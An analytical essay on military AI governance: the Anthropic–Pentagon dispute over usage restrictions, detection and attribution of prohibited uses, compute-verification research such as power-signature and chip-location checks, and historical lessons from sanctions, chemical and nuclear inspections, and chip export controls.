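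Anthropic had some power as a supplier. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude and required Anthropic to keep providing the service in the meantime, so switching was clearly hard. In April the company announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and the White House discussed working with Anthropic on it. The National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, reportedly began to use Mythos while the designation was in dispute. Officials were evidently willing to deal with Anthropic when nobody else had a similar product. It is not public whether they accepted its restrictions in return.

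### Who deterred whom

In this dispute the government also threatened Anthropic, and its threat was larger. Anthropic's agreement was worth up to $200 million, while the company estimated that the government's measures together could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. If another supplier puts the potential loss at $3 billion and thinks there is a 10% chance of similar treatment, its expected loss is $300 million, more than Anthropic's entire agreement was worth. The cheapest way to avoid that loss is to accept the Pentagon's terms or not to sell to the military at all. Careful suppliers may choose not to sell, leaving the work to less careful ones.

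Lin thought the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic to warn other companies. Henderson warned that any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. Contractors may now be more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. This caution could also weaken detection, because publicity is one of the few ways outsiders can learn of a dangerous use.

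But Anthropic refused despite the threat, and the damage so far seems smaller than it feared. The government cited reports that the company's revenue had grown in the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because the court had already suspended most of the measures by then. A company with many civilian customers can survive losing military work much more easily than a defence contractor whose only large customer is the Pentagon.

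The mid-sized state has less leverage over its foreign contractor. It can't blacklist the contractor in the contractor's home country or force it to drop a restriction, so the contractor risks only the sale. If the state has no other source and the software runs on the contractor's own servers, a refusal could seriously constrain the state. A state that expects this will insist on a copy it can run itself, or use a model that anyone can download.

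### Could suppliers refuse together?

If Anthropic's rivals had insisted on the same two restrictions, the Pentagon would have had no comparable supplier to switch to. But a joint refusal fails as soon as one capable supplier gives in. If five suppliers each independently have a 90% chance of holding out, the chance that all five hold out is 0.9^5, or 59%. With eight suppliers, it falls to 43%. Once the others have refused, the last company faces the greatest pressure to agree, since it can win the whole market by doing so.

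Restrictions by American drug makers have slowed executions and made them more expensive for states, but have not stopped them. In 2011 the only American producer of an anaesthetic used in executions stopped making it, and other companies gradually barred prisons from buying their products for this purpose. By 2016, when Pfizer joined them, no approved manufacturer was openly selling the usual drugs for executions. Several states postponed executions for years. Some then obtained drugs from small pharmacies that mix their own, and in 2024 Alabama began using nitrogen gas. An army could also look for substitutes, and it has a much larger budget than a prison.

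Those companies adopted their policies separately. A joint policy could have broken American antitrust law, which restricts agreements among competitors not to deal with a customer. Good intentions are not a reliable defence. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees. AI companies could argue that their case differs because they were not asking for more money, but in 1978 the court had also rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger public safety. A court might judge a joint refusal to build autonomous weapons more leniently, but companies could not be sure of that, and the government they refused would also be responsible for enforcing antitrust law.

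Suppliers can more safely adopt the same restriction independently, without agreeing with each other to do so. They can also lobby Congress together for a law that binds every supplier and the Pentagon, such as the Senate committee's framework for the 2027 defence bill. Employees of OpenAI and Google backed Anthropic in court in a personal capacity, so there is some support for such limits inside its rivals.

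Even if every supplier lawfully refused, the government might be able to override them. The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to give priority to defence orders. It is unsettled whether the president could also use it to make a company drop a usage restriction or retrain a model, but the government's case for trying would be strongest if it could not buy the product elsewhere.

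## Detecting prohibited military uses and proving who is responsible

Anthropic could not enforce its restrictions because it could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. Fines, damages and withheld payments also fail if nobody notices a violation or nobody can prove who committed it. The difficulty of detecting a violation and proving who is responsible depends heavily on what the rule prohibits.

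### What there is to see

A rule could prohibit a large training run, the possession of a capability, its deployment in a weapon, or a particular use.

| What to detect | Main evidence | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| A large training run | Electricity use, chip sales, the activity of the chips | The data centre's operator, power companies, chip makers, and inspectors if the operator admits them |
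| Possession of a capability | The model and its test results | The developer and anyone it allows to test the model |
| Deployment in a weapon | The weapon's computer and software | The army, the manufacturer, and whoever captures the weapon |
| A particular use | Usage logs, targeting records, remains of the attack | The company running the model, the army, and investigators who reach the site |

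Large training runs are the easiest to detect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Ten thousand of these chips use roughly as much electricity as 10,000 American homes, and very few companies make the chips, so there are power bills and sales records to check.

Much military AI doesn't need computing power on this scale. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) reports that Ukraine's army uses models about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, running on small Nvidia computers with roughly a fourteenth of the power of one data-centre chip. It also describes a dataset of Chinese origin for training software to find radars and missile components on American and allied destroyers. The contractor's vehicle-finding software would probably be similarly small, so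 a limit on large training runs would not affect it.

Testing a model is the only way to find out what it can do. A model that can identify trucks in drone video may also be able to identify ambulances, and nobody can tell from its file size. Gupta and Reddie want governments to test what systems can do when used in a weapon and to keep updating the tests. But testers need access to the system, and an army has little reason to give that access to a rival. Test results are also weak evidence of intent, because software that helps one army attack ambulances could help another avoid them.

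Wreckage can reveal that a military has deployed AI-capable weapons. Ukrainian investigators have found Nvidia's small Jetson computers in downed Russian drones, which shows that the drones could run AI on board but not who or what chose their targets. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that the same exploding drone might need a person's approval to attack on one mission and attack without it on the next.

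A case from Libya shows how hard it can be to establish whether a person controlled an attack. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that drones, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2, had hunted down retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. The panel wrote that such weapons could attack without a connection to an operator, but did not establish whether anyone was controlling them at the time. The manufacturer later said that the Kargu-2 attacks only when an operator tells it to.

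The best evidence of a particular use is usually in computer records. A company that runs a model on its own servers can log every request. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its Claude coding tool and closed the accounts involved. It concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had been using the tool to try to break into about thirty organisations. An army's targeting records could reveal even more, such as the score a system gave a person and how long an analyst looked at it, but the army decides who reads them. Outsiders may have to rely on survivors, bomb fragments or informants. The public learned of Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, in 2024 because intelligence officers described it to journalists. Israel disputes their account of how the army used it.

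### Proposals for checking AI agreements

Verification, in which a state agrees to let others check that it keeps a commitment, could give inspectors much better evidence than wreckage. Most proposals for AI concern data centres. Baker and colleagues divide the task into two parts. Inspectors have to check that the work a state declares is what it says and is allowed, and they have to check that it isn't doing other work in secret. Six sources of evidence could help:

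- security features inside the chips, which record what the chips do
- network taps, which are devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signals from outside
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

Baker and colleagues think that a complete version of any one of these methods could verify compliance alone, and that several together would cover one another's weaknesses. But many of the technical tools don't exist yet, and states could probably get around the ones that do. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), written by its scientific advisers, suggests a similar mix of audits, software records, hardware and whistleblower protection.

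Scher and Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that governments should track AI chips, because finding a secret data centre would be difficult. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require states to declare their large computing sites and accept continuous on-site checks of how they use the chips.

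AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes a method that needs almost no new technology. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies and read their internal messages, work logs and code. Chip makers' sales records, satellite images and electricity data would help expose hidden sites. The article plays down the loss of trade secrets, arguing that spies can already steal most of them. Governments might accept this argument for commercial laboratories, but they would be very unlikely to let a rival's inspectors into an army's targeting unit.

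These plans exist only on paper, and so does some of the equipment that other plans would need. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 hardware mechanisms from deployable to speculative and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least developed. One is a meter inside each chip that counts its calculations. Ansari cites an estimate that the meter would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become common enough. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would record all traffic between a data centre and the outside world, but it is still only a schematic design.

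### What researchers have tested

Researchers have tested power measurements fairly thoroughly. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) attached a current sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia chip and recorded the electrical pattern of its permitted activity, either answering requests or sitting idle. A program flagged anything that looked different. It caught all 188 episodes of hidden training on the test day, typically about three seconds after they began, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted activity.

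An alarm in this system means only that the chip did something its owner had not declared. Undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI set off the alarm almost continuously. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an investigation but doesn't prove a violation. The method also requires an honest, complete recording of the permitted work, which would be much harder to get from a large data centre running many models than from one chip running a very small model.

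A meter on the whole building would be easier to install and protect. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this rhythm in simulated data. When the operator wasn't hiding anything, five minutes of data were enough to detect at least 96% of training runs, with false alarms in 1% of recordings. Against the best disguise they tried, a full day of data was still enough to detect at least 87% of runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small experiments, training with this disguise also took about two to four times as much computing power. These results are encouraging, but the study included no measurements from a real data centre, and other equipment with a similar rhythm can cause false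 alarms.

The chips' own sensor readings are another source of evidence. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used them to identify training with 98.2% accuracy across nine chip models. Kimpson and colleagues report that accuracy falls to between 43% and 87% for the hardest workloads when the operator disguises them.

A trusted server can also check roughly where a chip is by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that completes the round trip within five milliseconds can't be more than about 500 kilometres away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that a rudimentary version already works on Nvidia's H100 chips, and estimates that a server network would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million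 a year. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel recognised individual chips by their physical characteristics with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small tests.

Nvidia has built its own location checks, but it describes the monitoring service it is developing as optional. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require location checks for exported AI chips, through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips. The American chip industry's association called such tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Other governments may not welcome location checks. Reuters' *Nvidia builds location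 verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reports that China's cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in its chips after American calls for such checks.

Inspectors cannot tell what a chip is doing from its location alone. Avellar and Grunewald rate three ways of checking location as highly effective, including on-site inspection, but give that rating to neither of their two ways of checking use. Even on-site inspectors can be deceived. In a 2026 indictment, American prosecutors alleged that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro had conspired to smuggle chips to China in a scheme that involved dummy servers standing in for the missing ones.

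### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose inspectors monitor 1,000 data centres, five of which are breaking the rules. Their test catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags 5% of innocent sites. On average, it will flag 4.5 of the five violators, but also about 50 of the 995 innocent sites. A government that made an accusation after every alarm would be wrong about eleven times out of twelve. Most alarms are false because there are 199 innocent sites for every guilty one, not because the test is especially bad.

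A second test with the same error rates helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first test's.

| When inspectors act | Violators caught, out of 5 | Innocent sites flagged | Share of flagged sites that are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test raises an alarm | 4.5 | 50 | 8% |
| Both tests raise an alarm | 4.05 | 2.5 | 62% |
| Either test raises an alarm | 4.95 | 97 | 5% |

Requiring both alarms means missing almost one violator in five, but it makes an accusation much more credible. It also adds fairly little work, because inspectors need the second test only at the 54 or so sites that failed the first. Avellar and Grunewald recommend a similar approach for exported chips, in which automatic location checks would run all the time and video or on-site inspections would follow if something looked wrong.

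A second test helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. A weather simulation that calculates in regular cycles might set off both the building's power meter and the sensors on its chips. If half of the innocent sites that failed the first test also failed the second, only 14% of the sites that failed both would be guilty. Interviews with staff or a check of the site's purchases would be a better second test, because a weather simulation wouldn't affect the result.

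Constant monitoring also multiplies false alarms. Kimpson's sensor produces one every 8.8 hours, so 10,000 chips with one sensor each would produce more than 1,100 an hour. Inspectors would have to ignore single alarms and look for many chips changing at once, which is reasonable when they are searching for a large training run. At the simulated power study's false alarm rate of 0.1% a day, 1,000 innocent sites would produce about one false alarm every day.

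False alarms weaken deterrence because a violator can hide among them. If eleven of the last twelve alarms were false, other governments will hesitate to impose sanctions over the next one, and the state that triggered it can plausibly say that it is false too.

### Counting software

Software gives inspectors much less to count than missiles do. An army that declares 100 missiles but owns 130 has to hide 30 large objects, along with the vehicles and crews that handle them. American and Russian inspectors could visit the other country's bases and check the numbers. Counting copies of targeting software would mean little, because an army can load it onto a thousand drones overnight and delete it before an inspection.

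Inspectors could check which software a drone carries instead of counting copies of the software. They would calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with the hash of an approved version. This would show whether the drone carried the approved version that day, but the army could install something else after the inspectors left. Constant monitoring would detect such a change, but it might also reveal the drones' locations to a rival. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford University, describes checks on data centres as promising but predicts severe political obstacles to detailed checks on mobile AI devices such as weapons.

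Even a cooperative army may not know enough to help, because many buyers can't test the weapons they buy. The Future Society suggests giving independent assessors controlled access to sensitive systems. Such access seems more realistic for a buyer's own experts than for a rival's.

The major power's nuclear launch rule may be the hardest to detect. The instruction to launch unless an officer objects could be a few lines of code on a bunker computer, requiring no large training run or unusual chips. Observers at a launch exercise might learn more than software inspectors, since they could see whether an order goes out when the officers do nothing, but a nuclear power would be very reluctant to let a rival watch.

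### When nobody else runs the model

A provider can detect misuse only if requests pass through its servers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own hardware. The developer never sees the requests and can't withdraw the copies. After the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek, Pan and Cheng (2025) wrote in *Unleashing AI for Peace* that such models had made it impossible to detect misuse, enforce safeguards or verify what the models were used for. They were discussing terrorists seeking weapons of mass destruction, but armies can download these models too.

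Researchers linked to the Chinese army built ChatBIT, a military AI system, from the American company Meta's open-weight model Llama, although Llama's licence prohibited military use. Outsiders found out in 2024 because the researchers had published a paper about it. An army that published nothing could probably have done the same without anyone noticing.

The Pentagon's use of Claude showed that a provider can also lose the ability to monitor a model it never published, because monitoring depends on who controls the computers running it. Large open-weight models still need powerful chips, so chip sales records may at least show which armies could run them, but the small models on Ukrainian drones can't be traced this way.

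Pan and Cheng propose taxing AI products according to how much they could contribute to catastrophic weapons, and giving credits to developers that help prevent this. The tax could make a developer think harder before publishing a dangerous model. But it would not help expose an army that already had a copy, and that army would not pay the tax.

### From an attack to an accusation

Suppose the mid-sized state's drones kill sixty men in the besieged city one night. Hospital staff count the dead the next morning, and within two weeks investigators identify the drone model from fragments. Both the army and a local militia own this model, and the government blames the militia.

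After three months, a foreign intelligence agency intercepts a message in which an officer mentions the setting that marks every adult man as a combatant. The agency refuses to release the message, which is the best evidence anyone has, because the army would realise that someone was reading its messages and change its codes. Eight months after the attack, the agency's government announces "high confidence" that the army was responsible but publishes no proof. The accused government calls the statement a fabrication.

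An accusation like this combines three claims: that the army launched the drones, that software chose the victims by age and sex, and that someone with authority selected that setting. A state is responsible for what its army does, even when soldiers disobey orders, but it is usually responsible for a militia's actions only if it directed or controlled the operation. Investigators may be able to tell from the pattern of deaths that the attackers treated every man as a target, but they can't easily tell whether software or soldiers applied that rule. The distinction makes little difference to a charge of deliberately killing civilians, because the crime is the same, but it matters if the violated rule applies only to AI or if the victims want to sue the company that supplied the software.

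Real cases can take even longer. In July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine and killed 298 people. Investigators had wreckage, intercepted calls and photographs of the launcher, but they did not announce until May 2018 that it belonged to a Russian brigade. The European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible in 2025, eleven years after the attack, and Russia still denies it. Western governments tightened sanctions on Russia within two weeks of the crash, so a penalty doesn't always have to wait for a full investigation. But the launcher was a large vehicle that witnesses had photographed on the road, and bystanders can't see a setting in a targeting program.

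The earlier calculation gave the mid-sized state a 0.8 chance of attribution. Suppose instead that investigators have a 0.9 chance of identifying the army and, if they do, a 0.5 chance of finding proof of the setting. There is then a 0.6 chance that whoever holds the proof will release it. Together these make 0.27. With the chances of detection and enforcement still at 0.5 each, the chance of punishment is

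0.5 × 0.27 × 0.5 = 0.0675.

The state gains $100 billion from the unlawful use, so deterring it now requires a potential loss of about $1.5 trillion, three times as much as before. If the proof takes two years to emerge and other governments have lost interest by then, the chance of enforcement might fall to 0.2, and the necessary loss would rise to $3.7 trillion.

An intelligence agency that can't publish its evidence can show it privately to allies, or use it to direct investigators to proof they can publish, such as commercial satellite images. The company that runs the model can also make an accusation without a government's permission, as Anthropic did two months after it noticed the Chinese group. But Anthropic published few technical details that outsiders could check, and China rejected the accusation.

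An agreement could also make attribution easier by requiring armies to keep targeting records and show them to inspectors after a suspicious attack. Baker and colleagues note that a state's refusal to cooperate could itself count as a violation. Inspectors would then have to prove only that the army withheld its records, which is far simpler than proving what was in them. However, the mid-sized state would have to agree to this before the siege.

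## What sanctions, inspections and rewards have achieved against states

Governments have admitted inspectors and given up weapons because other states threatened or paid them. Researchers have studied economic sanctions far more than other forms of pressure. Sanctions restrict trade, finance or travel to make a government change its policy. They are the closest thing to a fine that one state can impose on another, because no court has to approve them.

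### How often sanctions succeed

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) covers 174 episodes between 1914 and 2000 and judges sanctions at least partly successful in 34% of them. It scores each case from 1 to 4 on how far the country imposing sanctions got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplies the two scores and counts 9 or more as a success. A case therefore counts if the goal was partly achieved (3) and sanctions made a modest contribution (3), but not if the goal was completely achieved (4) with only a minor contribution from sanctions (2).

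| Goal of the sanctions | Cases | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change, such as freeing a political prisoner | 43 | 51% |
| Changing a regime or making it more democratic | 80 | 31% |
| Weakening a country's military | 29 | 31% |
| Other major policy changes | 33 | 30% |
| Stopping a minor military adventure | 19 | 21% |

(The cases add up to more than 174 because some episodes had several goals or targets.)

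Sanctions also worked better between friendly countries, succeeding in 46% of cases where relations had been cordial and 19% where they had been hostile. Seven of the nine successes against hostile countries also involved military force or the threat of it. Democracies gave in 47% of the time and autocracies 28%. On most of these measures, the mid-sized state besieging a city would probably be in the group least likely to give in, unless it depended heavily on an ally that disapproved.

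The true success rate may be far below 34%. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) rechecked the 40 successes that an earlier edition of the study had found among 115 cases, and accepted only five. Pape attributed 18 of the others to military force or foreign-backed coups, and judged that in eight the target made no meaningful concession, six were trade disputes, and three had unclear outcomes. For example, the study had credited sanctions with Greece's withdrawal of its troops from Bulgaria in 1925, but the League of Nations had rejected sanctions and planned a show of naval force instead.

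Pape credits sanctions only if no other explanation is more convincing. If a government holds out against them for years and then gives in soon after a military threat, he credits the threat. Kimberly Elliott, one of Hufbauer's co-authors, replied that their study had asked whether sanctions contributed to an outcome, not whether they alone had caused it. Pape answered in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*, but the two sides are largely answering different questions. Pape's is the relevant one for anyone who hopes economic pressure can replace force. However, his recount could only lower the success rate, because he checked only the successes for mistakes. Some of his rulings are also debatable. He attributes Britain's retreat from Suez in 1956 to a Soviet nuclear threat, whereas many historians give more weight to American pressure on the pound.

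Both counts can also miss cases in which the threat of sanctions was enough. Suppose a country threatens 100 governments with sanctions and 60 give in at once. It imposes sanctions on the other 40, and ten of those give in later. A study that counted only imposed sanctions would report a success rate of 25%, although 70 of the 100 governments gave in.

*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) covers 1,412 cases, including 567 that never went beyond a threat. The success rate of these cases depends on whether a negotiated settlement counts as a success and on how one treats the 388 cases that were ongoing or had no clear outcome.

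| What counts as success | All cases | Cases with a known outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The target gave in, fully or partly | 27% | 38% |
| The target gave in or the two sides settled | 41% | 56% |

On the broader definition, 45% of the successes came before anyone had imposed sanctions. This is good evidence that threats matter, but nearly half of the cases were trade disputes, which Pape excludes. Knowing that a government will cut a tariff under pressure does little to predict how one that is winning a siege would respond. Governments also use sanctions for very different purposes. Of the 186 cases from 2000 to 2005 that did not concern trade, 71 were American threats to make countries that had joined the International Criminal Court exempt Americans from prosecution.

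*Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) reviews more recent data, up to 2023, which support the same conclusion. Sanctions that aim to prevent a war succeed more often than those that aim to end one. Even very costly sanctions seldom make a state stop a military operation it has begun, especially if its government is authoritarian. One reason is that other customers replace those the state loses. China and India bought 26% of Russia's crude oil exports in 2021 and close to 75% in early 2023. The best time to threaten the mid-sized state is therefore before the siege. A threat that worked then might not appear in any database, because a government can drop a plan quietly.

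Companies are easier to influence than states. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas paid $8.9 billion in penalties for processing payments for countries under American sanctions. A targeting software company with customers in the United States would have similar reasons to be careful, regardless of what the army that bought its software decided to do.

### Chemical weapons and the limits of a declaration

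The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires its members to declare their chemical weapons and destroy them under inspection. By July 2023, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes that members had declared (OPCW, 2023). No other treaty has eliminated so large a declared arsenal of weapons of mass destruction under inspection.

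Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It was under pressure from the United States and Russia and wanted to avoid American airstrikes, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*. Ships took away about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals in 2014, and inspectors later confirmed the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared. But Syrian forces attacked the town of Khan Shaykhun with sarin in 2017, and there was a chlorine attack on Douma in 2018. The United States responded with airstrikes both times, according to Flatoff's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026).

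Establishing responsibility took a long time and had little effect. In October 2017, a joint team from the United Nations and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government for the attack on Khan Shaykhun. Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate the next month. Members of the convention then gave the OPCW its own power to identify perpetrators, and in 2020 its investigators found the Syrian air force responsible for three attacks on Ltamenah in March 2017. The organisation gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining chemical weapons. Syria did not, and in April 2021 the members suspended some of its rights, including its vote. Iklé had worried about this situation, in which detection succeeds but the consequences are too weak to matter.

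Inspectors got proper access only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets in May 2026, and that more than 100 sites may have been involved in the programme beyond the 26 Syria had declared. Sampson's *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition* (2026) reports that some of the bombs were of the type dropped on Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that Syria had destroyed at least 42 bombs by September, the first such destruction since 2014. The work is difficult even with a cooperative government. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders vanished from a site in the Aleppo area that inspectors already knew about.

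Syria's new government is also investigating people who worked on the programme. The New Arab's *Remnants of Assad's chemical weapons program recovered* reports that several suspects were major generals under Assad and that at least four were already on Western sanctions lists. Investigators could reach them much more easily once their side had lost power, as was also the case with Rodrigo Duterte.

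Syria's 2013 declaration of its chemical weapons did some good, because Assad could no longer use the 1,300 tonnes that had left the country. But Syria made it under threat of military force, and inspectors could verify the declared stockpile far more easily than they could find hidden weapons.

### Nuclear and biological inspections

Before 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared at Tuwaitha, a research complex near Baghdad. Its inspectors found nothing wrong, while Iraqi scientists worked on enriching uranium for a bomb in other buildings at the same complex. The IAEA's rules were mainly about accounting for declared material, and the inspectors had no routine right to enter those buildings.

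After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere, but Iraq resisted. In September 1991 its soldiers held 44 inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors refused to hand back documents about the nuclear weapons programme. Over the following years inspectors destroyed the programme's equipment and buildings. The UN kept broad sanctions on Iraq until 2003, which caused terrible suffering among ordinary Iraqis. After the invasion that year, American investigators concluded that Iraq had not restarted the programme. Inspections backed by force and sanctions had worked, but governments that expected Iraq to cheat did not believe it.

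The IAEA also tightened its rules for other countries through the Additional Protocol, which it adopted in 1997. A state that joins must declare much more of its nuclear industry and admit inspectors at short notice to places it has not declared. Inspectors can swab surfaces for tiny particles of uranium, which may remain long after the equipment is removed. More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force, but joining is voluntary. North Korea never signed it, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

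The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections. The Soviet Union helped to draft it, signed it, and then expanded the secret programme that Vladimir Pasechnik exposed in 1989. A major clue had come in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted the military's role. Two years later researchers showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the same day.

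Negotiators spent years drafting rules for biological weapons inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that the inspections would miss cheaters and expose commercial and defence secrets. A laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that grows anthrax for weapons. Both American objections also apply to inspections of military AI.

### Paying states to disarm

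When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads were in Ukraine, the third-largest such arsenal in the world. In January 1994 Ukraine agreed with the United States and Russia to give them up. Russia would supply fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations and forgive some of its debts, and the United States would help pay for dismantling the missiles. In the first stage of the exchange, due within ten months, Russia was to send fuel containing 100 tonnes of uranium and Ukraine was to send at least 200 warheads. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States also promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it.

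The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996, and it received its fuel. The deal achieved full nuclear disarmament, but payment was only one of the causes. Russia controlled the launch codes, maintaining the warheads would have been very expensive, and the new country badly needed Western recognition and aid. Its parliament had declared in 1990 that it wanted Ukraine to be free of nuclear weapons.

The security promises failed. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. The memorandum obliged nobody to defend Ukraine, which had already given up its nuclear weapons, the only leverage it had. Other governments may conclude that they should accept fuel and money for their weapons but put little trust in security promises.

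In June 1994 the United States was considering an attack on North Korea's nuclear complex at Yongbyon. That October the two countries instead signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea would freeze and eventually dismantle its reactors, which could produce plutonium for bombs. In return it would receive two reactors of a type less suited to making weapons, with a target date of 2003, and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first was running. The two sides also promised to move towards normal relations.

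The plutonium freeze held for eight years, with inspectors at the site. North Korea never finished two larger reactors that could together have produced material for dozens of bombs a year. But Congress was reluctant to pay for the oil, which often arrived late, and the United States lifted few sanctions before 2000. Workers poured the first concrete for the new reactors promised in the deal only in August 2002. Meanwhile, North Korea had secretly obtained uranium enrichment technology from Pakistan. The deal collapsed after the United States confronted North Korea about it in October 2002. The oil stopped, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in 2006 it tested a bomb.

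Historians disagree about whether North Korea always meant to cheat or was protecting itself against American delays. Either way, the payments depended mainly on the reactors staying frozen, which inspectors could see, so North Korea could keep collecting the oil while it worked on uranium elsewhere. The Ukrainian exchange was easier to check because each warhead's arrival in Russia could be confirmed.

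### What chip controls have done to China

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. These restrictions are closer to what Pape calls a strategic embargo, which withholds critical goods to delay an adversary's military progress. He would not call them an economic sanction, so his count of five successes in 115 sanctions cases is little guide to whether they will work. An embargo is a form of denial, and it can work even if China never changes its policy.

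Smugglers have certainly got AI chips into China despite the export controls. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that they had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, most likely about 140,000. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, and the indictment over dummy servers followed in 2026. Developers can also get around the controls without smuggling chips. In 2025 four Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives and trained a model there on rented servers.

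It is harder to say how far the controls have slowed Chinese developers. DeepSeek trained the model that made it famous on about 2,000 H800 chips, which Nvidia had weakened to comply with the first version of the rules. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. Some of that gap presumably comes from the controls, but American companies also have more money and had a head start.

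The damage to Chinese chip making is clearer. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, could produce no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Other analysts put the number several times higher, partly because Huawei had stockpiled foreign components. Even the higher estimates were well below Nvidia's output, and Nvidia's chips were better.

A delay of several months in training the largest models could matter for cyberattacks or military planning, but it matters much less for the small models that run on drones.

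### Could chips buy an agreement?

The United States could also offer to relax the controls in return for limits on AI. In 2024 Cullen O'Keefe, a legal researcher, suggested a version of this called "Chips for Peace". The United States and its allies would regulate their own most powerful AI systems, share the benefits with countries that did the same, and use their hold on the chip supply to stop outsiders from undercutting them. The idea borrows from the American offer in the 1950s to share civilian nuclear technology with countries that promised not to build bombs with it.

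A bargain with China would have to settle who gives up what first. If China admitted inspectors to its large data centres for a year and the United States then sold it 500,000 advanced chips, China could expel the inspectors the day after delivery and keep the chips. Selling 125,000 every three months would help, because China would lose the remaining deliveries if it broke the agreement, but this works only until the last delivery. Renting China the same computing power from data centres outside China would be safer for the United States, which could cut off access at any time, but China would dislike the arrangement for that reason.

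The value of the offer also depends on how much China wants the chips. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20, a weakened Nvidia chip, partly to help domestic producers. The United States has also already given away some of its leverage. In December 2025 President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell China the much more powerful H200 in return for 25% of the revenue, without asking for limits on military AI.

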